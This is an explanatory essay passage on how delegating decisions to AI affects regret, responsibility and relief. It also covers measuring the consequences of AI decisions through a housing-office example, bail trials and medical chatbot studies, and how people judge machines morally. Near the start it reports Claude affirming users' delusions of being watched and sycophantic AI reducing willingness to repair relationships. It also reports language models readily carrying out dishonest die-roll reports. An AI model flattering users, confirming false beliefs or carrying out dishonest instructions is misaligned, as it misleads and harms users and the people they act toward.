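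Most of the conversations behind the figure of 1 in 5,600 had nothing to do with personal messages, so it is not the chance of regretting a message that an AI wrote. The researchers could detect regret only when a user came back to the same conversation and expressed it, so they regard their figures as a lower bound. They also treated regret as one of the signs of a distorted action, so they would not have counted a user who sent the AI's message and was glad of it. Finding the real rate would require following a sample of people who had sent such messages and asking all of them whether they regretted it.

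Still, the complaint "it wasn't me" suggests that the user lacks her own reasons for the words she sent, and without them she can't meet the first condition for standing by a decision. She did choose to send the message, so she has something like the lorry driver's thought that he was the one who did it, though unlike him she could have stopped. Anyone about to send a drafted message can check in a minute whether they have their own reasons for it by closing the chat and explaining aloud why the message says what it does.

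The people with distorted beliefs reacted differently. Some came to think that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude had agreed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED". They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money. Yet most still expressed belief and no regret. If a researcher had measured only regret, these users would have looked like the satisfied ones.

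Sharma and colleagues also studied more than half a million conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Some had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and each of these groups received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when a user showed signs of having acted against her own values or made a judgement that was not hers, but it stayed above average when she had come to believe something false. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to treat a user's approval at the time as evidence that she will be able to live with what she does next.

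It also matters commercially, because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested one preference model, a program trained to pick helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the program picked. Selecting replies this way made little difference to how common disempowering ones were, so on these artificial prompts, standard training gave little protection against the problem but didn't make it notably worse.

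Using AI may also make people less likely to fulfil the duties that follow a decision. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and others, which found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship. Someone in that position may feel at ease, but she is further from taking responsibility for what she did because she is less inclined to put it right.

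### How decision researchers measure conflict and regret

Medical researchers have measured these feelings for decades. Annette O'Connor published the Decisional Conflict Scale in 1995. Patients rate 16 statements about whether they feel sure of their choice, informed about it and supported by others, whether they are clear about what matters to them, and whether they think the choice is good. Their ratings are converted to a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means the most conflict. Researchers usually use the scale around the time of the decision.

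The Decision Regret Scale, which Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003, measures regret after a decision using five statements. Each answer scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 25, with higher numbers for more regret, and the overall score is the average. Suppose a woman who has had a knee replaced agrees that it was the right decision (25), disagrees that she regrets it (25), and agrees that she would choose it again (25). She neither agrees nor disagrees that it did her a lot of harm (50), and strongly agrees that it was wise (0). Her overall score is 25.

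The statement about harm is about the result more than the decision. If the same woman had caught a serious infection in hospital, her score would probably rise even though she had chosen just as well. So the regret scale reflects both the outcome and the quality of the choice.

Decisional conflict scores have a different weakness, since they depend on how informed people feel. If a chatbot confidently tells a patient something false, she may feel certain and well informed, and so get an excellent score. Researchers therefore often also test what patients know.

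Research on decision aids, such as booklets, videos and websites that set out a patient's options, gives some idea of how people might feel after making decisions with AI, although most of these aids involved no AI. Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials of them for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2024. People who used an aid felt better informed and clearer about their values than people who did not, but they regretted their decisions about as much.

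In a trial published in 2021, Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues tested an aid that did use AI. They randomised 129 adults with knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement. Both groups received educational material. One group also worked through their own preferences and saw a machine-learning program's estimate of how much an operation would help someone like them. The main outcome was the quality of the decision rather than regret, and the researchers measured it with a questionnaire that includes a knowledge test. The group with the AI aid scored about 20 percentage points higher and were more satisfied with their consultations. More of them also received the treatment they preferred, 84 per cent against 73, but in a trial of this size that difference could easily be chance.

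This is encouraging, but the exercise on preferences may explain much of the effect, since the patients who saw the predictions also did the exercise. They also discussed the results with a surgeon, who could correct a misunderstanding. Someone who asks a chatbot about her knee at home does not have a structured exercise or a surgeon to help her.

### When somebody else bears the result

People who decide for others may also involve a machine in order to feel less responsible. Economists study this with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave each "allocator" $10 to divide. Allocators could involve ChatGPT in the decision, and it would then carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Although using ChatGPT made the experiment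 much longer, about 35 per cent of allocators chose to, and they gave significantly less than those who did not.

Allocators whom the researchers classed as prosocial, and who presumably feel worse about keeping the money, were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT than self-interested ones. So were allocators who thought the AI more responsible for the decision. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that people use the AI to feel less bad about a selfish choice. To test whether using any software would have the same effect, they ran a version in which an ordinary program with no appearance of agency replaced ChatGPT and followed the same steps.

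The inference is plausible, though it relies on what people gave to judge how they felt. If it is right, very little involvement by a machine is enough to produce the effect. The machine's part was limited to a payment code, and the allocator knew who would get the money.

The allocator in the dictator game does not face a tragic choice, however. She has no conflicting duty, only a wish to keep the cash, so her relief is not the kind that Danaher defends. An experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology comes closer to a tragic choice. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked people to choose between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both charities are highly effective, and both treatments reduce the risk that young children die. The choice did not affect the participants'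 own pay, and the researchers carried out one choice in ten.

Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI and half to another participant. In the first study, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17 per cent of those offered the AI delegated, against 6.75 per cent of those offered a person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the corresponding figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. It is surprising that more people delegated to the AI, because surveys generally find that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Still, a large majority in every group kept the decision for themselves.

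People who found the choice hard were much more likely to delegate it. In the second study, 41 per cent of those who called it very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8 per cent of those who called it very easy. But making the choice more unpleasant had no clear effect. Participants who had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy delegated about as often as those deciding which donation to make.

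People who delegated also felt less responsible. They rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and about a quarter of a point lower still if they had delegated to an AI. These are correlations, and people who feel little responsibility to begin with may be more likely to delegate. A randomized comparison gives somewhat stronger evidence. The researchers told some participants that the donation was real and others that it was hypothetical. When the donation was real, and there was something to be responsible for, participants delegated to the AI more often (29.7 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent when it was hypothetical) and to a person less often (15.9 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent).

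In the first study, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason, and 12 of those 27 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Yet the researchers had told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. It was a neural network trained to imitate the participants who had decided for themselves.

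Hüholt and Szech suspect that people convince themselves to trust AI because that trust justifies delegating to it. In the second study, they asked everyone to rate AI's ability to make such decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Since the researchers assigned these conditions at random, the difference is hard to explain by prior opinions. Some people may have rated AI more highly to excuse themselves, but the difference is small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale.

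The Karlsruhe experiment cannot show whether delegators felt relief or regret afterwards. The researchers told participants that they would never learn which charity received the money if they delegated, so that their feelings about the result would not affect the choice. In real decisions, people usually do learn the result. For example, a doctor who lets software allocate a ventilator will know by the evening who got it.

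Delegating can also make it easier to do something plainly wrong. A 2025 paper in *Nature* by Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants could earn more by lying about the roll of a die. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to have a machine report for them. About 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for what to report, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they just set a dial between accuracy and profit.

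The participants with the dial never had to say, even to themselves, "report a six when I roll a two". They could ask for profit and let the machine misreport the rolls. In further experiments, participants gave plain-language instructions to human agents or large language models. They did not consistently request more cheating from the machines than from people, but the machines were far more likely to carry out a fully dishonest request. A human assistant may refuse, and that possibility gives people a reason to reconsider asking.

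Köbis and his co-authors counted lies and did not measure guilt, so their results are more relevant to responsibility than to relief. For a hospital or a benefits office, the lesson is about how staff give instructions to software. A manager who tells it to "reduce the waiting list" can set that goal without specifying which patients will wait longer. Having to write that down would make her look at what she is choosing.

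### Relatives who decide for a patient

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors commonly ask her family what she would have wanted. Élie Azoulay and colleagues (2005) surveyed 284 relatives of patients in French intensive care units, 90 days after the patient had died or left the unit. A third had symptoms that put them at risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, as did 82 per cent of those who had shared in a decision about the end of the patient's life. Bereavement must account for some of that difference, since these patients were dying, but guilt about the decision itself is also common. David Wendler and Annette Rid (2011) reviewed 40 studies of people who had made treatment decisions for others. At least a third felt an emotional burden, often for months and sometimes for years, and many doubted that they had chosen correctly.

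Wendler and Rid also found that relatives often coped better when they knew what the patient wanted, but relatives frequently don't know. Researchers have asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and asked their relatives to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies in 2006 and found that the relatives had been right 68 per cent of the time.

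Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would use the stated wishes of similar people to estimate what a patient would choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, in which developers would adapt a language model to the patient's emails, messages and other writing, and to her past medical choices. The relative would still decide in either version, but with better evidence.

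This kind of relief is more modest than Danaher's, and more promising. It tries to remove the decision-maker's doubt while leaving them responsible. For example, a daughter may have to decide whether her mother should go on a ventilator. If a well-tested predictor gives an 85 per cent chance that her mother would refuse, and this fits what the daughter remembers, she can later explain the decision in terms her mother would have recognised. She can also endorse it, provided she asked how accurate the predictor was for patients like her mother.

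But the expected comfort is extrapolated from relatives who coped better, and they generally knew the patient's wishes from the patient, through a conversation or a signed document. A probability from a computer may not console relatives in the same way. It could also make them feel worse. If a daughter is sure that her mother would have wanted every treatment, and the program predicts the opposite, she must either override the prediction or act against her own knowledge of her mother, and she may feel guilty either way. Critics also object that a prediction based on other people's wishes, however accurate, is not a choice the patient made.

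A hospital could find out by running a trial. It would ask patients about their wishes while they were still well enough to answer, then offer the predictor to a random half of the families who later had to decide. The hospital could compare each decision with what the patient had said, and measure the relatives' distress three and twelve months later. It would need both results, because a predictor that comforted families while leading them to the wrong treatment would be worse than having no predictor.

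### Which of this ease is deserved

To show that people are right to feel at ease with a decision, a study must measure both how they feel and what they know or can justify. The knee trial comes closest to doing this. Patients who used the AI aid understood their options better and were more satisfied with the consultation, and better understanding is a good reason to be more satisfied. Relatives who knew what the patient wanted also had good reason to feel less troubled, though they hadn't learned this from a machine.

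The clearest cases of people feeling at ease without good reason are the Claude users who acted on a delusion and remained content. The Karlsruhe participants who delegated to the AI are harder to classify. They had no basis for believing it would decide better, so they could not have defended trusting it. But both charities were excellent, and a participant could reasonably have said she was happy with either. Tontrup and Sprigman's allocators had no such defence for keeping more of the money, if they really did feel better about it.

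In the UK advice trial, people who took the advice ended up no happier than those who discussed hobbies, and nobody asked them what they would do differently, so the trial belongs in neither group. The users who regretted their messages were uneasy, and many of them were right to be, since they had sent people they cared about words they could not defend. Köbis and his colleagues found that people cheat more readily when they delegate the task, which is a reason to distrust any comfort that delegating brings.

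A satisfaction survey is therefore not enough to judge a system already in use. A hospital that wants to know whether its software helps staff live with their decisions could go back to a few dozen cases after six months. It should ask each doctor how she feels about the case, and then what decided it.

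## How to measure the consequences of an AI's choices

Asking staff how they feel about a decision, and what decided it, leaves out what happened to the people they decided about. To find that out, an organisation has to compare results with and without the machine, and settle what counts as a good result before it looks. It can work in this order:

1. Name everyone the decisions affect, and the period over which to count the effects.
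2. Put a value on each kind of error.
3. Choose the baseline.
4. Compare people alone, the machine alone, and the two together.
5. Look separately for rare, very large harms and for errors that the machine repeats across many cases.

In an invented example, a city's housing office decides 10,000 applications for emergency shelter a year. Of the applicants, 6,000 have nowhere to sleep, and 4,000 could stay with a friend or relative. The office wants to give rooms to the 6,000 and is considering software that would grant or refuse each application.

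### Who is affected, and for how long

Counting only the applicants misses other people the decisions affect. One application may cover a parent and three children. And if the office gives a room to a man who could have stayed with his sister, someone further down the list sleeps outside, and her name isn't in his file.

The length of time over which consequences are counted can change which errors look worse. Suppose a person whom the office wrongly refuses spends 100 nights without shelter, and a wrongly granted room keeps somebody else outside for 20 nights. An office that stopped counting after two weeks would record 14 nights for each error and conclude that they were equally bad, when a wrong refusal causes five times as many nights outside.

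### What each error costs

The office can now add up the harm in a year:

nights lost = 100 × wrong refusals + 20 × wrong grants

Staff working alone make 400 wrong refusals and 800 wrong grants, which account for 40,000 + 16,000 = 56,000 nights. The table compares them with the machine alone and with the machine when staff review its every decision. The last column counts each wrong refusal and each wrong grant as 60 nights.

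| | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | All errors | Nights lost (100 and 20) | Nights lost (60 and 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 56,000 | 72,000 |
| Machine alone | 600 | 200 | 800 | 64,000 | 48,000 |
| Machine with full staff review | 340 | 160 | 500 | 37,200 | 30,000 |

The machine alone makes a third fewer errors than staff but does more harm, because most of its errors are wrongful refusals, the more harmful kind. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the software is right 92 per cent of the time and the staff only 88 per cent. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the machine alone would do less harm than the staff.

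The machine makes 200 more wrong refusals and 600 fewer wrong grants than staff do, so their errors are equally harmful overall if a wrong refusal is exactly three times as bad as a wrong grant. The office's managers only have to agree whether the ratio is above or below three, not on a precise figure.

The machine with full review comes first in both columns because it makes the fewest errors of each kind, so it would come first however serious each kind of error is. This kind of result is worth checking for before arguing about values.

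The size of each loss should also affect how the office sets up the software. If the software estimates a probability p that an applicant has nowhere to sleep, refusing her loses 100p nights on average, and granting her a room loses 20(1 − p). Refusing is worse whenever p is above one in six. Refusing everyone below 50 per cent gives the two errors equal weight, perhaps because nobody told the supplier that one is worse. The office should ask for a lower threshold before rejecting the software.

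Anyone who measures harm in nights without shelter still has to justify that unit. Counting nights leaves out a child's missed school and the fear of sleeping in a doorway. Also, wrongly granting someone a room in summer, when rooms stand empty, may not deprive anyone else of a night's shelter. Even if everyone accepts the figures, they may disagree about whether a lower total is enough to justify a decision.

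### Choosing the baseline

The machine with full review saves 18,800 nights a year compared with staff alone. But under full review the software and a person both check every application, and some of the improvement may come simply from checking twice. Suppose that a second caseworker reading every file would have cut the errors to 300 wrong refusals and 600 wrong grants, or 42,000 nights. Compared with two caseworkers, the machine with full review would save only 4,800 nights a year.

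The right baseline is therefore what the office would have done with the same money and staff time. If it would never have paid for a second reader, the fair comparison is with staff alone.

Last year's results are a poor baseline if last winter was colder or a hostel closed in the spring, because the difference between the years then includes those effects as well as the software's. Perfection is also the wrong baseline, because wrongly refusing 340 people, though bad, is better than wrongly refusing 400. The office should also count any nights that applicants spend outside while they wait for the review.

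### Why one result proves little

Suppose that in January the office refuses a man who then spends 100 nights outside. His application gave good reason to think he could stay with his brother. Based on it, the chance that he had nowhere to go was 2 per cent, far below the one in six at which refusing becomes the worse choice. Like the doctor whose younger patient died, the office made the choice with the better expected outcome, but the actual outcome was terrible.

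People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

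The doctor knew the same things in both versions. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation gave the man an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, against 10 without it. His death doesn't change that estimate. Baron and Hershey call the students' mistake outcome bias. They also found it when patients made the choice themselves and when people chose between gambles for money.

Each student rated both versions of a case at separate points in the questionnaire, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The bias was larger, at about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still about 0.6 among people who said that outcomes should not count, so knowing about outcome bias evidently does little to protect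 against it.

When a housing office reviews a refusal, it can guard better against hindsight by giving the reviewer only what was on file on the day of the decision. It can reveal what happened to the applicant after the reviewer has written down a judgement.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. We can also learn probabilities from the outcomes of many similar decisions, much as someone can learn what is in an unfamiliar pack of cards by drawing from it repeatedly. This works well for AI systems because they make so many similar decisions.

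The trial has to cover many applications, though. If the office tried the machine with review on 1,000 applications and staff alone on another 1,000, it should expect about 34 wrong refusals from the machine with review and 40 from staff alone. Chance typically shifts that difference by about eight, so the trial would fail to show the better system ahead roughly one time in four. With 10,000 applications on each side, this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time.

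### The outcomes nobody sees

A real office would not have the error counts in the table. It never learns how an applicant it refused would have fared with a room, or whether an applicant it gave a room would have found a bed elsewhere. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Banks and courts have the same problem. A bank can see when a borrower defaults, but not whether someone it turned down would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* notes that this imbalance may push decision-makers to be harsher than they should be, since their harsh mistakes never come to light. In the housing office, staff can easily notice an unused room, but not a person sleeping in a car across town. A manager who tried to reduce visible errors would grant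 fewer rooms by mistake, but might wrongly refuse more people, which does more harm.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to get round the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by comparing strict and lenient judges, who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and researchers can see how those people behave. In a simulation published as a working paper in 2017, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

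These figures did much to raise hopes for algorithms in court, but they came from a simulation in which the algorithm's choices replaced the judges'. In practice, judges usually make the final decision, and they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Researchers need an experiment with real judges to find out how they use the advice.

### How a randomised trial fills the gap

A housing office could run a randomized trial over two years and 20,000 applications. Staff would review the AI's decision on a random half of the applications and decide the other half without it. The office would then contact everyone it had refused and ask where they had slept since.

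Suppose it finds the following:

| Refused applicants | Staff alone | Machine with review |
|---|---|---|
| Had nowhere to sleep | 400 | 340 |
| Found a bed elsewhere | 3,200 | 3,840 |

The top row counts wrong refusals, so the office can see that the machine group had 60 fewer. It cannot see the wrong grants, because nobody knows which people with rooms would have managed without one. But chance decided which group each application went into, so both groups should contain about the same number of people, N, who could have found a bed. Each of them was either correctly refused or wrongly given a room. Staff alone correctly refused 3,200 of them and so made N − 3,200 wrong grants, while the machine group made N − 3,840. Subtracting one from the other removes N and shows that the machine group made about 640 fewer wrong grants, even though the office does not know the total in either group.

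*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets out this method and its conditions. The machine's advice must affect people only through the decision, so staff should not tell applicants what the machine recommended. What staff learn from the machine in one case must not influence how they decide later cases without it. For the housing office, refused applicants who are sleeping outside would be the hardest to contact. If it missed many of them, it would undercount its worst errors.

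Ben-Michael, the statistician Kosuke Imai and their co-authors applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge there can release someone without payment or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, based on their age and criminal history. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw it.

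The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, and is presented as an illustration of the method. A judge could err by releasing someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Seeing the system's recommendation made no significant difference to how often judges made either error. It did have some influence on their decisions, since judges who saw it differed from the system in about 25 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for judges who did not. When a judge and the system differed, the system's recommendation was usually harsher.

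No court let the system decide alone, but the researchers could estimate how it would have performed because they knew what it recommended in every case. The outcome was missing only when the system would have released someone from whom the judge required bail, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for those people. Even allowing for that uncertainty, the system alone would have required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judges did. It was not clearly better or worse than the judges at avoiding the release of people who were then rearrested.

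The researchers also had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, decide the same cases, and it too was harsher than the judges. This is weak evidence about newer models because Llama 3 is old and had only the dozen or so facts that go into the scoring system, whereas the judges saw the person face to face.

As in the housing case, the ranking depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. When Ben-Michael and colleagues counted new crimes of any kind, judges alone were better than the system alone if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was rearrested. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, they repeated the calculation for violent crime only, and judges alone were better even if unnecessary bail was only about a third as bad. The system alone was not clearly better at any ratio between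 0.01 and 100.

### When a better decision changes nothing

In the full trial, the recommendations changed decisions modestly but again had no clear effect on outcomes, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent avoided cash bail when the recommendation was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. Across all risk scores, 28 per cent of people in cases with a recommendation committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent in cases without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

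Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses: the scores were poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have prevented few crimes.

Counting errors doesn't always show whether a decision helped. Ben-Michael and his colleagues treat bail as correct whenever the person would have been rearrested after an unconditional release, even if bail would not have prevented the rearrest. They acknowledge this limitation and say that removing it would take stronger assumptions. The housing office should therefore check that its rooms keep people off the street. If the only hostel refuses dogs and many applicants won't leave theirs, better decisions about who gets a room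 will prevent fewer nights on the street than the table suggests.

### Testing the person and the machine together

A machine that does very well alone may still fail to help the people who use it, so a weak scoring system may not explain the Dane County result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios written by doctors. One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, another a new mother who was exhausted and constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a language model, and a control group used any source they liked.

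The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all from 2024. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

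The conversations help to explain the gap. In the university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe people who did not know what information the model needed. Small changes in the wording of a question also produced very different answers, and the replies often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. A test that gave the model the complete scenario would not reveal any of these problems. Bean and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures.

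The participants were imagining somebody else's symptoms. A person with a real headache can describe it better and has more reason to try, and newer models may ask better questions. So the percentages may not hold for a patient using a chatbot today, but the reason for testing the person and the chatbot together still applies.

A developer can also design software so that users don't need to know what to ask. For example, a clinic's software could read the notes its doctors already write and warn them of possible mistakes. The doctors would not have to guess what information the software needed, but they would still have to decide which warnings to act on.

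Adding a person's judgement to a machine's does not always help. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments in 2024. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that AI alone did better on decision tasks than people and AI together, although the teams did well on creative tasks such as producing text and images. People who were already better than the AI tended to gain from working with it. When the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse, presumably because they could not tell which of its answers to overrule.

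*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people become better at judging both their own accuracy and an AI's when someone tells them the correct answer after each case. Housing staff rarely get this feedback because they don't find out what happened to the applicants they refused. The trial's follow-up calls would be useful for training as well as measurement if the office shared the answers with caseworkers.

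The office should also check that its reviewers read the cases they approve. In the invented case, full review reduces the harm from 64,000 nights to 37,200. If staff properly check only some cases and approve the rest unread, the harm rises in proportion to the share left unread. If they check fewer than about 30 per cent, it exceeds the 56,000 nights that result from staff working alone, and the office would do better without the machine, even though a person still signs every decision.

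### Rare disasters and repeated mistakes

An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a faulty update makes the software refuse everyone for a month, and that staff trust the software enough to let the refusals through. About 500 people with nowhere to go apply each month, so the fault would cause roughly 50,000 nights without a place to stay. The expected harm is only 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 such nights a year, which would not change the ranking in the table. But if the fault occurred, that month's refusals would do more harm than the system does in a normal year.

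Someone who cares only about expected nights will add the 1,000 and make no further adjustment. Even by that measure, the sum is probably too low, because the figure of 100 nights assumes that a refused applicant eventually finds a charity bed or a friend's sofa. If 500 people need one in the same month, many will search for much longer.

A year without deaths is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose an office handles 10,000 applications in a year and nobody dies after a wrong refusal. If the true risk were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no deaths would still be about (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or 5 per cent. So the office can't confidently rule out that the system causes three deaths in an average year. It has to look for failures, for example by testing the software on applications with missing pages or impossible dates, and by setting an alarm for any day when refusals jump.

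Repeated mistakes are easier to find, if someone looks for them. In the Dane County study, Ben-Michael and colleagues set Llama 3 to give the same answer every time it received the same prompt. That makes an experiment easier to check, but in ordinary use a mistake about one person would recur for everyone whose case has the same facts.

A woman who has left a violent partner may still have her name on their tenancy. A caseworker might wrongly conclude that she has a home, but if she applies again, another may telephone her and learn that she has left. Software that treats a tenancy as proof of a home will refuse her each time, along with every other woman in her position. If 200 of the machine's 600 wrong refusals were of this kind, the table would look the same as if those 200 were spread randomly across applicants.

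To find the pattern, the office can sort the wrong refusals by what the applicants have in common. It can also take the file of someone the software refused, remove the tenancy, and see whether the decision changes. Correcting the rule once would then help all 200 women, and would be far easier than retraining every caseworker. If nothing else changed, lost nights under the software alone would fall from 64,000 to 44,000, and it would do less harm than staff alone. The office would still have to repeat the comparison, because the correction might also have changed the software's decisions about other people.

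## Whether good outcomes are enough to justify an AI's choice

Suppose the housing office corrects the tenancy rule, repeats its comparison, and finds that applicants now spend fewer nights outside when the software makes the decisions than when staff do. A consequentialist would consider this enough reason to use the software, provided the office had counted every consequence that matters. Other people would first want to know how the software reaches its decisions. Psychologists have found that most of us give more weight to consequences when we judge machines than when we judge each other, although recent experiments suggest that this pattern is less general than it first seemed.

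### Harm, intention and machines

*How Humans Judge Machines*, by Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, reports more than 80 experiments in which participants read about an action and its result, and were randomly assigned to read that either a person or a machine had done it. In one scenario an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another a tsunami alert fails to reach a coastal town. Hidalgo explains in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that when people judged a machine, their ratings of wrongness depended almost entirely on the harm. When they judged a person, their ratings depended mostly on harm multiplied by intention, so they were more forgiving of accidents.

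Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this again with 625 people in the UK. Everyone read nine scenarios about "Alice", who was a person for one group and a machine for the other four, and rated each of her actions for harm (H), intention (I) and wrongness (W). On scales from 0 to 1, these formulas fitted the answers best:

- for a person, W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
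- for a machine, W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

Putting extreme values into the formulas shows how they differ.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm by accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Deliberate but harmless act (H = 0, I = 1) | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Severe harm on purpose (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The difference is largest for accidents. Intention still counts for machines, so it is a slight overstatement to say that people judge machines by outcomes. Harm and intention explain about half of the variation in people's judgments of a person and about a quarter in their judgments of machines, so the formulas are only rough summaries.

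Zhang and her co-authors also varied how they described the machine. Some groups read that it could plan and act, which psychologists call agency, and some that it could feel. When the machine seemed to have more agency, the predicted wrongness of a severe accident fell from 0.58 to 0.41, close to the figure for a person. Describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI as having low to moderate agency and little capacity to feel. If people come to see more agency in AI systems, they may start to excuse the systems' accidents as they excuse each other's. This could happen even if the systems themselves don't change. The experiment altered only a few words of description, and Zhang and her co-authors warn that a marketing team could do the same.

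### The robot at the railway switch

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the scenario, a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it to a side rail, where it will kill one. Participants expected a robot to divert the train more strongly than they expected a human to. Later work found that people also blame a robot more for failing to act, and *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) reports similar patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

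A larger experiment in August 2025 gave a different result. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, registered their analysis in advance and put the same case to 1,002 American adults. They added two versions that mentioned the company's engineers.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
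| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The gap between the repairman and the plain robot in the last column is in the same direction as the one Malle's team found, but it could easily be due to chance. Mentioning the engineers made more difference, although some of those comparisons are borderline too. This seems odd, because every robot has programmers. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter rules because programmers decide in advance, with time to think. If so, people may judge a machine by its results partly because they forget that somebody designed it.

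Other studies also count against the idea that people want machines only to maximise total benefit. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people, who thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Chen and Xie also cite work by Kneer and Viehoff in which people were more likely to want fairness put before total welfare when an AI, rather than a human, was dividing scarce resources. A hospital board should consider these findings before assuming that the public wants ventilator software only to maximise total benefit.

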